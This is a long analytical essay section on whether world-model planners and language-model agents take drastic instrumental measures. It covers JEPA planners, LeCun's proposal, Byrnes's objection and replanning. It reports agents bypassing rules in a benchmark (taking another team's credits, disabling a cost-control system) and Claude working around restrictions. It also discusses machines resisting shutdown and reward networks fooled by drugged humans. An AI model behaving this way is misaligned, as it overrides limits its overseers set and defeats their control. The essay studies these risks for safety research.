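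A cost that counts steps also favors faster plans, so the planner would press on the table whenever that brought the cup sooner than reaching carefully. A designer could correct this by raising $c(s,a)$ for harmful steps, but would then have to specify the harms.

### Learning how far away the goal is

Nobody can calculate the exact cost-to-go for a robot arm in an ordinary room, so researchers train networks to approximate it. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the discounted number of steps between the two scenes.

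They used implicit Q-learning, which learns from recordings how well an agent could do by choosing the best of the recorded actions. The method updates its estimate for each scene from its estimate for the next one, so if one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C, it can learn that C is reachable from A even if no recording shows the whole route. The learned cost can reflect a detour longer than any in the training data.

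They tested it with random starts and goals in two simple simulated worlds. In a square room divided by a wall with a door, the best version succeeded 71% of the time when the training data contained small movements and 96% when they contained larger ones, compared with 55% and 89% for an encoder with standard JEPA training. In mazes, success rose from 54% to 63%. The best version replaced ordinary distance with a quasi-distance, which can differ between the way there and the way back. This matters for physical tasks because knocking a glass off a table takes one step, while restoring it may take many.

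Destrade and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to inaccurate estimates for distant goals. Discounting is part of the reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, one extra step changes the cost by 0.90 when the goal is ten steps away, but by only 0.02 when it is 400 steps away. Small errors in the network can easily hide a difference of that size, so the planner's foresight weakens as the goal gets farther away.

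Its formula is still the distance between a predicted embedding and a goal embedding. The extra foresight comes entirely from how the encoder was trained, so we can't determine a planner's effective horizon from just its cost function and the number of steps it predicts.

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) uses a simpler training signal. It extends LeWorldModel with a small network that estimates the number of steps from one scene to another. If two scenes come from the same recording, the target is the number of steps between them, and if they come from different recordings, training pushes the estimate up. The recorded number of steps can't be lower than the true cost-to-go, and the two are equal only where the demonstrator took the shortest route.

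On Push-T recordings held back from training, the new estimate ranked pairs of scenes by the number of steps between them far better than embedding distance did (rank correlation 0.95 versus 0.65). Using it as the planning cost raised success from 97.4% to 100% in the two-room world. In the cube-moving task, Bai and Xiong kept embedding distance as the planning cost and used the step counts only to train the encoder, which raised success by 14.2 percentage points. They found that learned step counts work best when the task is mainly to find a route, while embedding distance works best when contact between objects matters most.

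The clearest evidence that the cost alone can supply the missing foresight comes from *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, October 2026). The paper kept LeWorldModel's encoder, world model and planner and replaced only the terminal cost. The new cost is the length of the shortest path to the goal through a graph that links each of many training embeddings to its nearest neighbours. In the two-room world, with goals 75 steps away, success rose from 27% to about 95%. With the old cost, even sampling four times as many plans per round did not close the gap. The new cost kept its advantage when the simulator replaced the world model, so it wasn't just making up for poor predictions.

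Their maps of the two-room world show that, near the goal, plain embedding distance ranked positions almost perfectly. Farther away, it no longer rose with the length of the route, and it formed local minima where the agent got stuck. The doorway problem that Mylonas and Spyropoulos had measured, and solved with their own learned cost function, was therefore mostly a fault in the cost function. A planner that fails to take detours may need only a different distance measure to start taking them.

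All these costs depend on recorded behaviour. If nobody in the recordings tilts a table to fetch something, nothing in the data trains a step-count network to rate a tilted table as progress. Bai and Xiong's training signal may even make that rating less likely, because it raises the estimated cost between scenes from different recordings. For now, this makes planners that use learned costs more cautious than they would be with the true cost-to-go. Because the caution comes from the data, more varied recordings, or an agent that experiments for itself, would reduce it.

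### Gathering materials in Minecraft

Agents in the video game *Minecraft* come closer to gathering resources. To dig up a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, stone and iron ore, in roughly that order. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an agent called Dreamer was the first to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a planned series of lessons. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that its successor, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. Instead of playing the game during training, it practised inside a world model that had learned from those recordings.

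Both agents practise on imagined sequences much shorter than a full game. A learned value estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends, just as the cost-to-go estimates later costs. Collecting wood can therefore look worthwhile to the agent even though the diamond lies far beyond the end of any single imagined sequence.

This is good evidence that an agent can have long effective foresight even if it imagines only a short way ahead, and the wood and iron are resources, since a player can use them for many things. It is weaker evidence that an agent will work out for itself which resources to gather. In the usual version of the task, the agent also earns a reward for each of a dozen items on the way to the diamond, so the designers have already specified what to collect. Dreamer also learns from rewards and trains a policy, whereas an embedding-distance planner has only a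 picture of the finished scene. If that picture showed a diamond in the player's hand, the planner would need a very good learned cost to count gathering logs as progress.

### LeCun's proposal

In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, a co-author of several of these planners, proposed combining a hierarchy, a learned cost and built-in goals in one machine. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a world-model company. His lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) describes the machine's parts. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what actions will do, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, and a short-term memory stores past states and their costs.

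The cost comes from two modules. The intrinsic cost is fixed in advance and measures how bad the present state is for the machine, much as pain does for an animal. The 2022 paper suggests terms for physical damage, low energy reserves, curiosity, and human company and praise, and says the machine must not be able to change them. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so it can extend the machine's foresight beyond the imagined sequence, as a value-guided encoder does for a goal image.

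For a particular job, the planner minimizes a task cost together with guardrail costs. In symbols, with $s_t$ as the predicted state after $t$ steps, it looks for

$$\arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \left[ C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i G_i(s_t) \right]$$

The task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the last state is from the goal, and each guardrail $G_i$ is a fixed penalty for something unsafe. V-JEPA 2-AC minimizes only the first term. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, so they can penalize a collision halfway through a plan, which a terminal cost would miss.

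The higher levels have guardrails too. In LeCun's example of hierarchical planning, a person in an office at New York University wants to be in Paris. The highest level reduces the distance to Paris by getting to the airport, the next level gets to the airport by taking a taxi, and so on down to standing up from the chair. These levels form the stack of short horizons described above, with an effective horizon of many hours.

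LeCun argues that such a machine would be steerable and safe by design, because it can act only to minimize objectives people give it. A language model's good behaviour instead comes from fine-tuning, which LeCun thinks can't cover every prompt. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that in August 2025 LeCun named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these to the instincts that evolution built into animals.

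How much a guardrail protects depends on how the planner uses it. If the planner adds penalties to the task cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them, just as it can outweigh a penalty on effort. If the planner instead rejects every plan it predicts will break a rule, no gain can make it accept such a plan. This would stop the arm from tilting the table for a distant cup, if the rule covers tilting and the world model predicts the tilt.

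### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. He objects partly to the selfish-sounding drives, because a machine that dislikes low energy reserves has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and a curious machine has a reason to resist anyone who would end its experiments. The critic makes this worse because it can predict the cost of being unplugged long before it happens. Byrnes argues that removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because a machine that wants to design a better solar cell would also have a reason to resist being stopped.

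The rest of the objection concerns kindness. Since the 2022 paper contains very little about how to build it in, Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each moment by how happy the humans in it look and whether they praise the robot. Engineers would train a network to reproduce these ratings, then freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

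Byrnes expects this to fail in two places. The frozen network was trained only on ordinary scenes, but the planner searches for whatever scores best, including scenes unlike any in the training data. People strapped to beds on morphine drips, thanking the machine for keeping the drug flowing, might score very well. So might a film of happy people with textures that happen to confuse the network. The critic can go wrong in a similar way when it evaluates a kind of plan that was not in its training data. If it wrongly predicts a low cost for one strange plan among many, a thorough search is likely to find that plan.

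Byrnes claims only that the proposal gives no strong reason to expect such a machine to behave otherwise, not that it would certainly behave like this. Byrnes also doesn't think the problem is insoluble, since most humans have drives towards kindness and something in the brain must produce them. But nobody yet knows what to write into the intrinsic cost.

One repair that readers of the argument have proposed is to give the intrinsic cost the world model's internal representations instead of raw video, so that it could respond to what people feel and not only to how they look. Byrnes answers that people would then have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. A state might represent a person's physical pleasure or their distress, and the right label would depend on which.

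LeCun's general answer is that safety is an engineering problem and improves through repeated testing and correction, as it did for jet engines and cars. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a panel discussion, reports a comparison with aeroplane safety. LeCun has also argued that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a drive to dominate. In *Learning Abstractions*, he expects even AI systems smarter than their users to work like research assistants, with humans as "their boss".

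The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems haven't changed this view. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly built enclosures. In Seoul on 12 October, he again said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

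Those agents weren't objective-driven machines in LeCun's sense, so their behaviour doesn't test the proposal. But the diagnosis fits both LeCun's argument and Byrnes's. If an agent does exactly what it was asked and still causes harm, its objective leaves something out, which is premise 6. LeCun concludes that engineers should build better enclosures and guardrails, but Byrnes would ask what engineers should write into them.

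Byrnes also argues that this should not be left as one of many details to settle along the way. If someone planned to engineer a new intelligent species, he says, we would want to know how it would come to care about humans before the work continued.

The engineering comparison works well when failures are visible and small enough to learn from. If a robot arm tips over a table and breaks a few cups, its owners can add a rule before the next trial. LeCun's low-level rules also suit such machines, because sensors can measure how fast an arm moves and how close a person stands. No sensor measures empathy or subservience, so these would probably need trained networks of the kind Byrnes criticizes. Byrnes's objection becomes stronger the more a machine's safety depends on those networks and the more harm a first failure would do.

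### What carries over to a planner without a critic

V-JEPA 2-AC has no intrinsic cost and no critic, so much of the dispute doesn't apply to it. Its cost has no term for hunger or curiosity and doesn't reward staying switched on. Being switched off would affect its plan only if the world model predicted that this would change the final view. Its cost doesn't refer to happiness either, so it can't mistake a drugged patient for a happy one.

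LeCun's assurance doesn't apply to the arm either. The arm pursues whatever picture the user supplies, so it is steerable in that sense, but it has none of the guardrails that are supposed to make the design safe. Its safety depends on its short horizon, its small set of movements and the limits of its world model.

Byrnes's point about searching against a frozen network does apply, because the encoder is frozen and the planner looks for any predicted embedding close to the goal's, whether or not the scene behind it resembles the goal picture. The false valleys that You and colleagues found are examples of this mismatch, even in a simple two-room world. The agent there only got stuck, but an arm could just as easily push something in the wrong direction. Such errors make odd behaviour more likely, but they make drastic behaviour more likely only if drastic scenes happen to have embeddings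 close to the goal's.

A learned cost-to-go brings the planner closer to LeCun's design because it predicts future cost, as his critic does, though for the user's goal instead of built-in drives. Byrnes's concern about the critic then applies too, because the estimate can be falsely low for an unfamiliar plan. Accurate estimates can also lead to harm. If the learned cost correctly estimates that clearing the table or taking a tool from someone's hand would shorten the way to the goal, a one-step planner will start doing so unless a guardrail penalizes it.

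## Which drastic measures the planner can express and find

Premise 4 requires the agent's possible actions to include drastic measures. A robot arm that would gain by tipping over a table will do so only if its planner can express the movement and finds it while searching. The planner can choose only from a fixed set of actions, called its action space, and if it samples plans at random, it scores only the few it draws. A drastic plan can therefore be within the arm's abilities and still never be scored. Better models and faster computers improve the search, but they don't add actions to the action space.

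### What seven numbers can do

V-JEPA 2-AC describes each action with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. No setting of these numbers directly orders a spare part or copies the planner to another computer, so the planner cannot acquire most of the resources on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, however well it plans.

Assran and colleagues also cap the size of each action. They describe the cap as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, which would limit the absolute changes along the three axes to a total of 7.5 centimetres. But they give the largest possible movement as about 13 centimetres, which fits a cap of 7.5 centimetres on each axis, since the longest diagonal would then be √3 × 7.5 ≈ 13 centimetres. They chose the cap because larger actions lie relatively far outside the training data, not for safety, so a team with recordings of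 faster movements could raise it.

The cap applies to each action separately. Over the eighteen steps of a pick-and-place trial, the gripper could travel up to 2.3 metres, so the cap slows the arm but doesn't limit what it can reach.

Within these limits, the arm can push a glass off the table, drop whatever it is holding or hit someone's hand. It can also press hard on things, because an action specifies where the gripper should go but not how much force it may use. If the commanded position is below the table's surface, the arm pushes down on the table, and the force increases with the stiffness of the low-level controller that turns commands into motor torques. If this controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a command 13 centimetres below the surface produces 26 newtons, about the weight of 2.7 kilograms.

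*Touch-JEPA* (Kweon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured such forces in simulation. It compared a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the V-JEPA 2 encoder, with one whose encoder had also learned about contact from videos of human hands. Neither planner's objective included force. A lift counted as a success only if the object rose at least 10 centimetres and the total force on the fingertips never exceeded 8 newtons. The V-JEPA 2.1 planner succeeded in 27 of 50 scenes and the other planner in 43.

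In one scene, the V-JEPA 2.1 planner's grip peaked at 8.9 newtons and the other planner's at 5.7. Kweon and colleagues picked this scene because only the other planner succeeded in it. It therefore shows that a planner can exceed a force limit missing from its cost function, but not how often this happens. They also confined the hand to a fixed workspace. Unlike a cap on each step, this limit still protects whatever lies outside the workspace as the planner improves.

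The arm's capabilities also depend on what people leave within its reach. If someone puts a laptop on the table, the arm can type an email or place an order using the same seven numbers. The action space then contains measures its designers never considered, although a planner that moves at random would be very unlikely to find them. If each keypress has a one-in-fifty chance of being right, the chance of typing a particular twenty-character command is about one in 10³⁴.

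### Controllers that push harder the longer they fail

Ordinary control engineering has a clear case of a machine that responds to an unreachable target with stronger and stronger action. Most industrial controllers use a method called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe how it works. Leaving out the derivative term, the controller's output is

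$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $e$ is the error, the gap between the target and the measurement, and $k_p$ and $k_i$ are fixed settings. The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term adds up all past errors.

With the proportional term alone, the machine usually stops short of its target. In Åström and Murray's example, the remaining error is 50% of the target at a setting of 1 and 17% at a setting of 5, and the system becomes unstable at 8. The integral term removes the remaining error because it keeps changing as long as any error persists, so the output can't settle. Åström and Murray prove that if the system reaches a steady state, the error there is zero.

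An unreachable target rules out such a steady state. The controller keeps increasing its command until the heater is fully on or the valve fully open, which engineers call saturation. Calerga's *PID Windup* describes the feedback loop as broken at that point, because further increases no longer change anything. The integral still grows, which is called integrator windup. Its worst effects come when the target becomes reachable again. IEEE, the engineering association, explains that the accumulated sum is by then too large to reverse quickly, so the machine overshoots.

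In the room with the broken window, the thermostat is set to 25 degrees, but the heater can warm the room only to 20. Suppose a controller with only an integral term turns the heater fully on once the sum of past errors reaches 10 degree-hours. After ten hours at 20 degrees, the sum is 50. If someone then repairs the window and the room quickly warms past 25, the heater stays fully on until the sum falls back to 10, which takes another ten hours if the room averages 4 degrees too warm. Engineers prevent windup by pausing the sum while the heater is at its limit, or by capping it.

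An embedding-distance planner has no integral term and carries no record of past failures into the next cycle. Apart from chance differences in sampling, it produces the same plan for an arm that has spent an hour failing to reach a cup as for one that has just arrived in the same position.

Windup could still occur in the low-level controller. V-JEPA 2-AC waits for the arm to complete each movement before sending the next command. If the controller had an integral term and the commanded position lay inside the tabletop, the arm's force on the table could grow for as long as the system waited.

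The limits on a heater or a valve also stay the same however far away the target is. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) uses constraints that don't depend on the setpoint, so even a large change of target can't leave the controller without an allowed plan. V-JEPA 2-AC's limit on arm movement is also independent of the goal, so a more distant cup can make the arm move the full 13 centimetres at every step, but no farther.

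### Whether a short horizon makes control more forceful

A short horizon keeps a planner from fetching tools whose benefit comes late, but it may also make the planner's direct actions more violent. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the chapter *Model Predictive Control*, work through an example from process control. Their controller makes a single change to the input, such as a valve position, so that the predicted output equals the target exactly $J$ steps later. The size of the change is

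$$\Delta u = \frac{y_{\text{target}} - \hat y_J}{S_J}$$

Here $\hat y_J$ is the output predicted for step $J$ if the input stays as it is, and $S_J$ is how much a one-unit change in the input raises the output after $J$ steps. The formula does not penalize the size of the input change.

They apply it to a slow process with steps of five minutes. To raise the output by 1 and keep it there, the input eventually has to rise by 1 too. Their formula gives these first moves:

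| Steps ahead ($J$) | Share of the effect that has arrived ($S_J$) | First change in the input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 90% | 1.1 |

A controller that looks three steps ahead pushes about five times as hard as necessary, because it has to produce the whole result before most of the effect of its action has arrived. Seborg and colleagues find that larger values of $J$, the number of steps the controller looks ahead, give a slower response and smoother control.

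A robot arm moving through empty air has no such delay. It completes each movement before the planner makes a new plan, so a one-step planner whose goal is 5 centimetres away has no reason to move the arm 13. The delay matters more when the arm pushes other things. Suppose a cup has to slide 25 centimetres, and one step allows either a hard shove that moves it the whole way or a gentle push that moves it 5 centimetres. A one-step planner chooses the shove. With a horizon of five steps, five gentle pushes also bring the cup to its place, but a terminal cost gives both plans the same score, so the longer horizon gives the planner no reason to choose the gentle one.

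A penalty on actions would make the planner prefer the gentle plan. *Tune Weights*, from MathWorks' documentation for a widely used control toolbox, advises engineers with an unreliable model to increase the weight on changes to the input, which makes control more conservative. V-JEPA 2-AC has no such penalty, so only the cap on each action and the low-level controller's limits keep its movements small.

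Errors in the world model can also make the arm move less. In an example from Assran and colleagues, a 10-centimetre movement would have produced the goal image, but the planner's objective was lowest at about 5 centimetres. This is only one example, and a more accurate model would remove the shortfall.

### The odds of sampling a rare plan

Suppose a drastic plan needs seven particular steps in a row, and a random sample has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. The whole sequence then appears about once in ten million samples. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 8,000 samples per decision in its timed comparison, 800 in each of ten rounds. At that rate, a planner would draw the sequence about once in 1,250 decisions. This estimate is optimistic because only the first round draws from the broad starting distribution.

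The later rounds help if the planner gets partial credit for getting some steps right. Of the first 800 samples, about eight get the first two steps right. If those eight score better than the rest, the cross-entropy method keeps them and samples around them, so most of the next round may start with the right two steps. If each round adds two more correct steps, the search completes the sequence in four rounds.

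Many drastic plans don't reduce the embedding distance when they are only partly carried out. A cup on a tilting table stays where it is until the slope overcomes friction, and until then the tilt only makes the view less like the goal image. Fetching a stick starts with moving the gripper away from the cup. In both cases, the search discards samples that contain only the start of the plan and concentrates elsewhere. But if pressing on the table makes the cup slide at once, the search finds that plan as easily as an ordinary reach.

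With ten times as many samples, the search can find a sequence only one step longer at the same odds. Better suggestions help much more, as the table shows for a seven-step plan without partial credit.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of the whole sequence | Expected number in 8,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0008 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 78,125 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 128 | 63 |

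A learned policy that proposes plausible movements, like the one in LeWAM, makes the planner more likely to find whatever movements the policy has learned to propose. Movements it never proposes may be harder to find than with random sampling. The same applies to planners that search only over macro-actions learned from recordings. Any protection against drastic measures then depends on which behaviour people recorded.

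### A robot that picked up tools

*Improvisation through Physical Understanding* (Xie, Ebert and colleagues, 2019) tested almost exactly this, using a robot arm that had to use objects as tools without being told which object to use or how. Its planner predicts future camera images instead of embeddings. The user clicks on an object in the image and then on the place where it should go, and the planner minimizes the expected distance between the two, summed over all the predicted steps. It looks 21 steps ahead and searches by the cross-entropy method, with 100 samples in each of three rounds.

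People guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, mostly of sweeping, scraping and wiping, with twenty tools. Xie and colleagues trained a network on these demonstrations to propose action sequences for the first round of the search. The proposals depend on what is in front of the robot but not on the goal, so the planner still has to select those that would help reach it. The researchers also trained the video model on the demonstrations, more than 21,000 recordings of random movements, and 1,754 recordings of the robot trying out the proposals.

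They then tested the robot on ten tasks with familiar tools and ten with new ones, and measured how far the objects ended up from their targets. The table gives averages calculated from their per-task results.

| Method | Familiar tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with proposals | 6.4 cm | 5.6 cm |
| The same, with a video model trained only on random movements | 12.8 cm | 11.4 cm |
| Planning without proposals | 15.5 cm | 13.0 cm |
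| Imitation without planning | 17.0 cm | 14.1 cm |

The planner in the third row had the same video model as the first, trained on demonstrations, and lacked only the proposals, so comparing the two separates the search from the world model. Xie and colleagues report that this planner generally couldn't find the actions that grasp the tool, even though a built-in reflex made grasping much easier to find by closing the gripper whenever the hand came close to the table. Demonstrations were therefore necessary for the search in this experiment. They also improved the predictions, since the video model trained without them often predicted successful grasps that then failed.

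But the robot did more than repeat the demonstrations. With no ordinary tool available, it swept the rubbish aside with a water bottle. It used a tool to push two objects but pushed a single object directly. When Xie and colleagues restricted the arm to a marked region, the robot used an L-shaped hook to pull a cylinder towards itself.

The hook example closely resembles the stick example. Ordinary movements couldn't achieve the goal, so a planner that minimized distance first acquired a tool and then used it. The result wasn't drastic, and one illustrated case doesn't show how reliably this happens. But it does show that a planner with a finite horizon and a distance cost can acquire the means to an otherwise infeasible goal if it looks far enough ahead and its search starts from useful suggestions. The demonstrations only had to make grasping likely enough for the planner to discover by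 itself which object would help.

### Agents that type commands

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, including shell commands and requests to websites. One line can delete a database, start a hundred rented computers or move money between accounts. Whether premise 4 holds for such an agent depends on its account's permissions, which often extend well beyond what the task requires.

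A language model also makes the search easier. Random keystrokes would almost never produce a particular twenty-character command, but a language model may write it on the first attempt because it has learned from large amounts of text in which people use such commands. It works like the proposal network of Xie and colleagues, but with far broader training data.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how often such agents take forbidden shortcuts. It used seven office tasks in simulated computer systems, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds. The official options are to scale services down or request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the agent has to save the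 results of a training run before a cost-control system ends the run, and the shortcut is to disable that system.

The tasks include acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and ordinary rule-breaking. Each task has eight variants, which differ, for example, in whether the rules forbid the shortcut and whether the official procedure works. Ten models attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The instructions never suggested the shortcut, and a program checked the system's final state to see whether the agent had used it.

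The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The effects of the variants bear most directly on infeasible goals:

| Change to the task | Compared with | Effect on the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
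| Rules vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure made the goal unattainable by ordinary means, and the number of shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Emphasizing the task's importance had no effect. This is roughly what we would expect if agents respond to which options would achieve the goal rather than to urgency, although a language model may not rank its options the way a planner does. The last row supports premise 2, because agents used the permitted shortcut less when it brought no benefit.

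Agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, even when the official procedure was blocked. In the funding task, the model GLM-5.1 scaled down what it safely could, was still 500 credits short, and took the missing credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reached the same point, reported the shortfall, and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases they reviewed were genuine shortcuts towards the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits before breaking them. In a small follow-up on blocked tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. An embedding-distance planner has no comparable option, because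 reporting that the cup is out of reach doesn't bring the camera's view any closer to the goal image.

The tasks were short and affected no real users, so the 5.1% isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules at work. The benchmark also doesn't establish why the agents behaved as they did. Some models may have recognized the test without saying so, though the transcripts contain only 11 clear remarks about it being a test.

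In October 2026, Anthropic reported similar behaviour outside a benchmark, saying that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, and that in most of these cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The finding covers only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction.

### Actions, knowledge and training

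Training can greatly change how a language-model agent behaves, even when the actions available to it stay the same. Having more actions available than a robot arm may therefore not be enough to explain why these agents take drastic measures. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. At each of 16 stages, they gave it the same 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model judged whether each answer showed reasoning of this kind.

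The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers and rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. The last phase was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in that phase and fell to 11.8% by the end. The rate for a larger model of the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though it was measured only at the start and end of this process.

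The model could only write text at every stage, yet the rate at the peak was about four times the final rate. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking maths and code gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, but they didn't test this explanation. The exact rates are uncertain because two judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% near the peak. The prompts asked the model what it would do, so the study measures what it writes about shutdown, not what it would do with real tools.

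Language-model agents can also plan further ahead than V-JEPA 2-AC, carrying a plan through many commands, and they know what money, passwords and rules are for. They have learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which should make them less likely to take forbidden shortcuts. Comparing such an agent with a robot arm therefore can't show how much of the difference in behavior comes from the action space.

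A cleaner test would vary only whether the planner can tilt the table. Researchers could train a single world model on recordings of an arm at a table that tilts, then give the planner goals beyond the arm's reach, once with the table locked and once with it free to move. If the planner tilted the free table, the difference would come from the added action. If it didn't, the researchers could add the tilting plan to the samples by hand. If that plan ranked first, the planner would have left the table alone only because its search missed the plan, and a better search would remove that protection. If the plan ranked lower, the reason would be the planner's objective or its predictions.

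## How often the planner replans

A planner may find a seven-step way to tilt the table but never tilt it, because it carries out only the first step or two of each plan before searching again, and the next search may produce a different plan.

Suppose a planner looks $h$ steps ahead and carries out $k$ of them before it plans again. Its first plan ends at step $h$, its second at step $h + k$, and its $n$-th at step

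$$h + (n-1)k$$

If a planner has a horizon of five steps and replans after every step, its twentieth plan ends at step 24. Each plan ends one step later than the last, so many short plans can add up to a course of action longer than any one of them.

The control-engineering text *Model predictive control (MPC)* gives two reasons for replanning. A plan computed in advance relies on an exact model and goes wrong as soon as reality departs from that model. It also covers only a limited time, while many machines have to keep running.

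### What replanning corrects

A pole standing on a moving cart falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, balanced a simulated pole with a planner that looked ten steps ahead and replanned after every step. It kept the pole up in all ten trials, even with world models for which a standard linear controller built from the same model failed every time. They attribute this to the repeated replanning. But the linear controller also responds to every new observation, so the planner's success may be partly due to its search, which uses the full model instead of a linear approximation.

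Other experiments varied the replanning interval directly. In *Planning as Descent* (2025), one planner's success rate fell only from 98% to 90% when the interval rose from one step to four. Another planner's rate fell to 64% at an interval of four and 10% at an interval of 16. The first planner was trained on more varied and less skilful behaviour, which may have taught it to recover from mistakes. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) found that replanning at every step instead of every fifth step improved success by about 20% on average, mostly because the longer interval did badly in a few cases.

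Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, separated the effect of correcting errors from the effect of seeing farther ahead. They used sixteen simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. One version of their planner saw only the first camera image and then planned from its own predictions. The other received a new image after every step and made up to 100 plans per attempt.

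| Planning horizon | First image only | New image after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

New images added 7 percentage points at the short horizon and 16 at the long one. The five-step planner succeeded 76% of the time when it was given subgoals from an expert's run, each five steps away. Perfect prediction did not make up for the short horizon. With the real simulator in place of the world model, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Feedback helps a five-step planner correct its errors, but the planner still chooses whatever looks best five steps ahead.

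### Persistence under an infeasible goal

A planner has no rule for giving up on an infeasible goal, so it keeps trying until something external stops it. Without a step limit, a robot arm in a workshop could keep reaching all day for a cup that is too far away. Experiments do set a step limit. Oberweger and colleagues let the agent carry out a full plan of 25 simulator steps before replanning and stopped it after 50 steps, so it made at most two plans. Alrasheed and colleagues allowed up to 100 steps.

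In simple cases the arm would settle near the best state it can reach. But each replanning cycle also gives the search another chance, with the same odds, to find a rare plan. By the earlier estimate, a search with V-JEPA 2-AC's number of samples draws a particular seven-step plan about once in 1,250 decisions. The chance of drawing it at least once is about 8% over 100 decisions and about 63% over 1,250, which take five and a half hours at 16 seconds each.

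### Putting off the goal

A moving deadline can also keep a planner from reaching a goal that is well within its power. Suppose the arm needs ten steps to fetch the stick and use it to bring the distance to zero, and the planner has a horizon of ten steps and scores only the last imagined step. A plan that starts at once ends at a distance of zero, while a plan that idles for one step first ends at a distance of 1, so the arm starts fetching the stick at once.

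After the first step, the arm needs nine more, but the new plan again covers ten. The arm could now idle for one step and still finish at zero within the plan, so the planner scores moving now and waiting equally. With a horizon of 11 or more, this tie exists from the beginning.

In general, if $R$ steps remain, a plan that waits $w$ steps before starting still ends at zero as long as

$$w + R \le h$$

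If the planner always broke ties by waiting, it would stop $h - 1$ steps short of the goal and stay there. With a horizon of ten, the arm would stop after one step towards the stick, at a distance of 11 from the cup, farther away than it began. If the planner broke each tie with a coin toss, it would reach the goal but take about twice as long.

The cross-entropy method does something in between. Because it averages good samples, it tends to spread the movement evenly over the plan on a straight route. With a horizon of five, each plan's first action then covers a fifth of the remaining distance. After ten cycles about 11% of the distance is left, and the arm never quite reaches the goal, though it would if it carried out all five steps of its first plan.

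Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They trained a network to produce plans for LeWorldModel without a search. Each plan had five blocks of movement, and the training penalized only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. The plans came closest to the goal in the fifth block, even when the goal was only one block away.

Their tests of the ordinary cross-entropy search suggest the same conclusion. On Push-T, the search succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block and in 90% when it carried out all five blocks before replanning. Procrastination would explain the gap, but so would noisy searches whose successive plans contradict each other.

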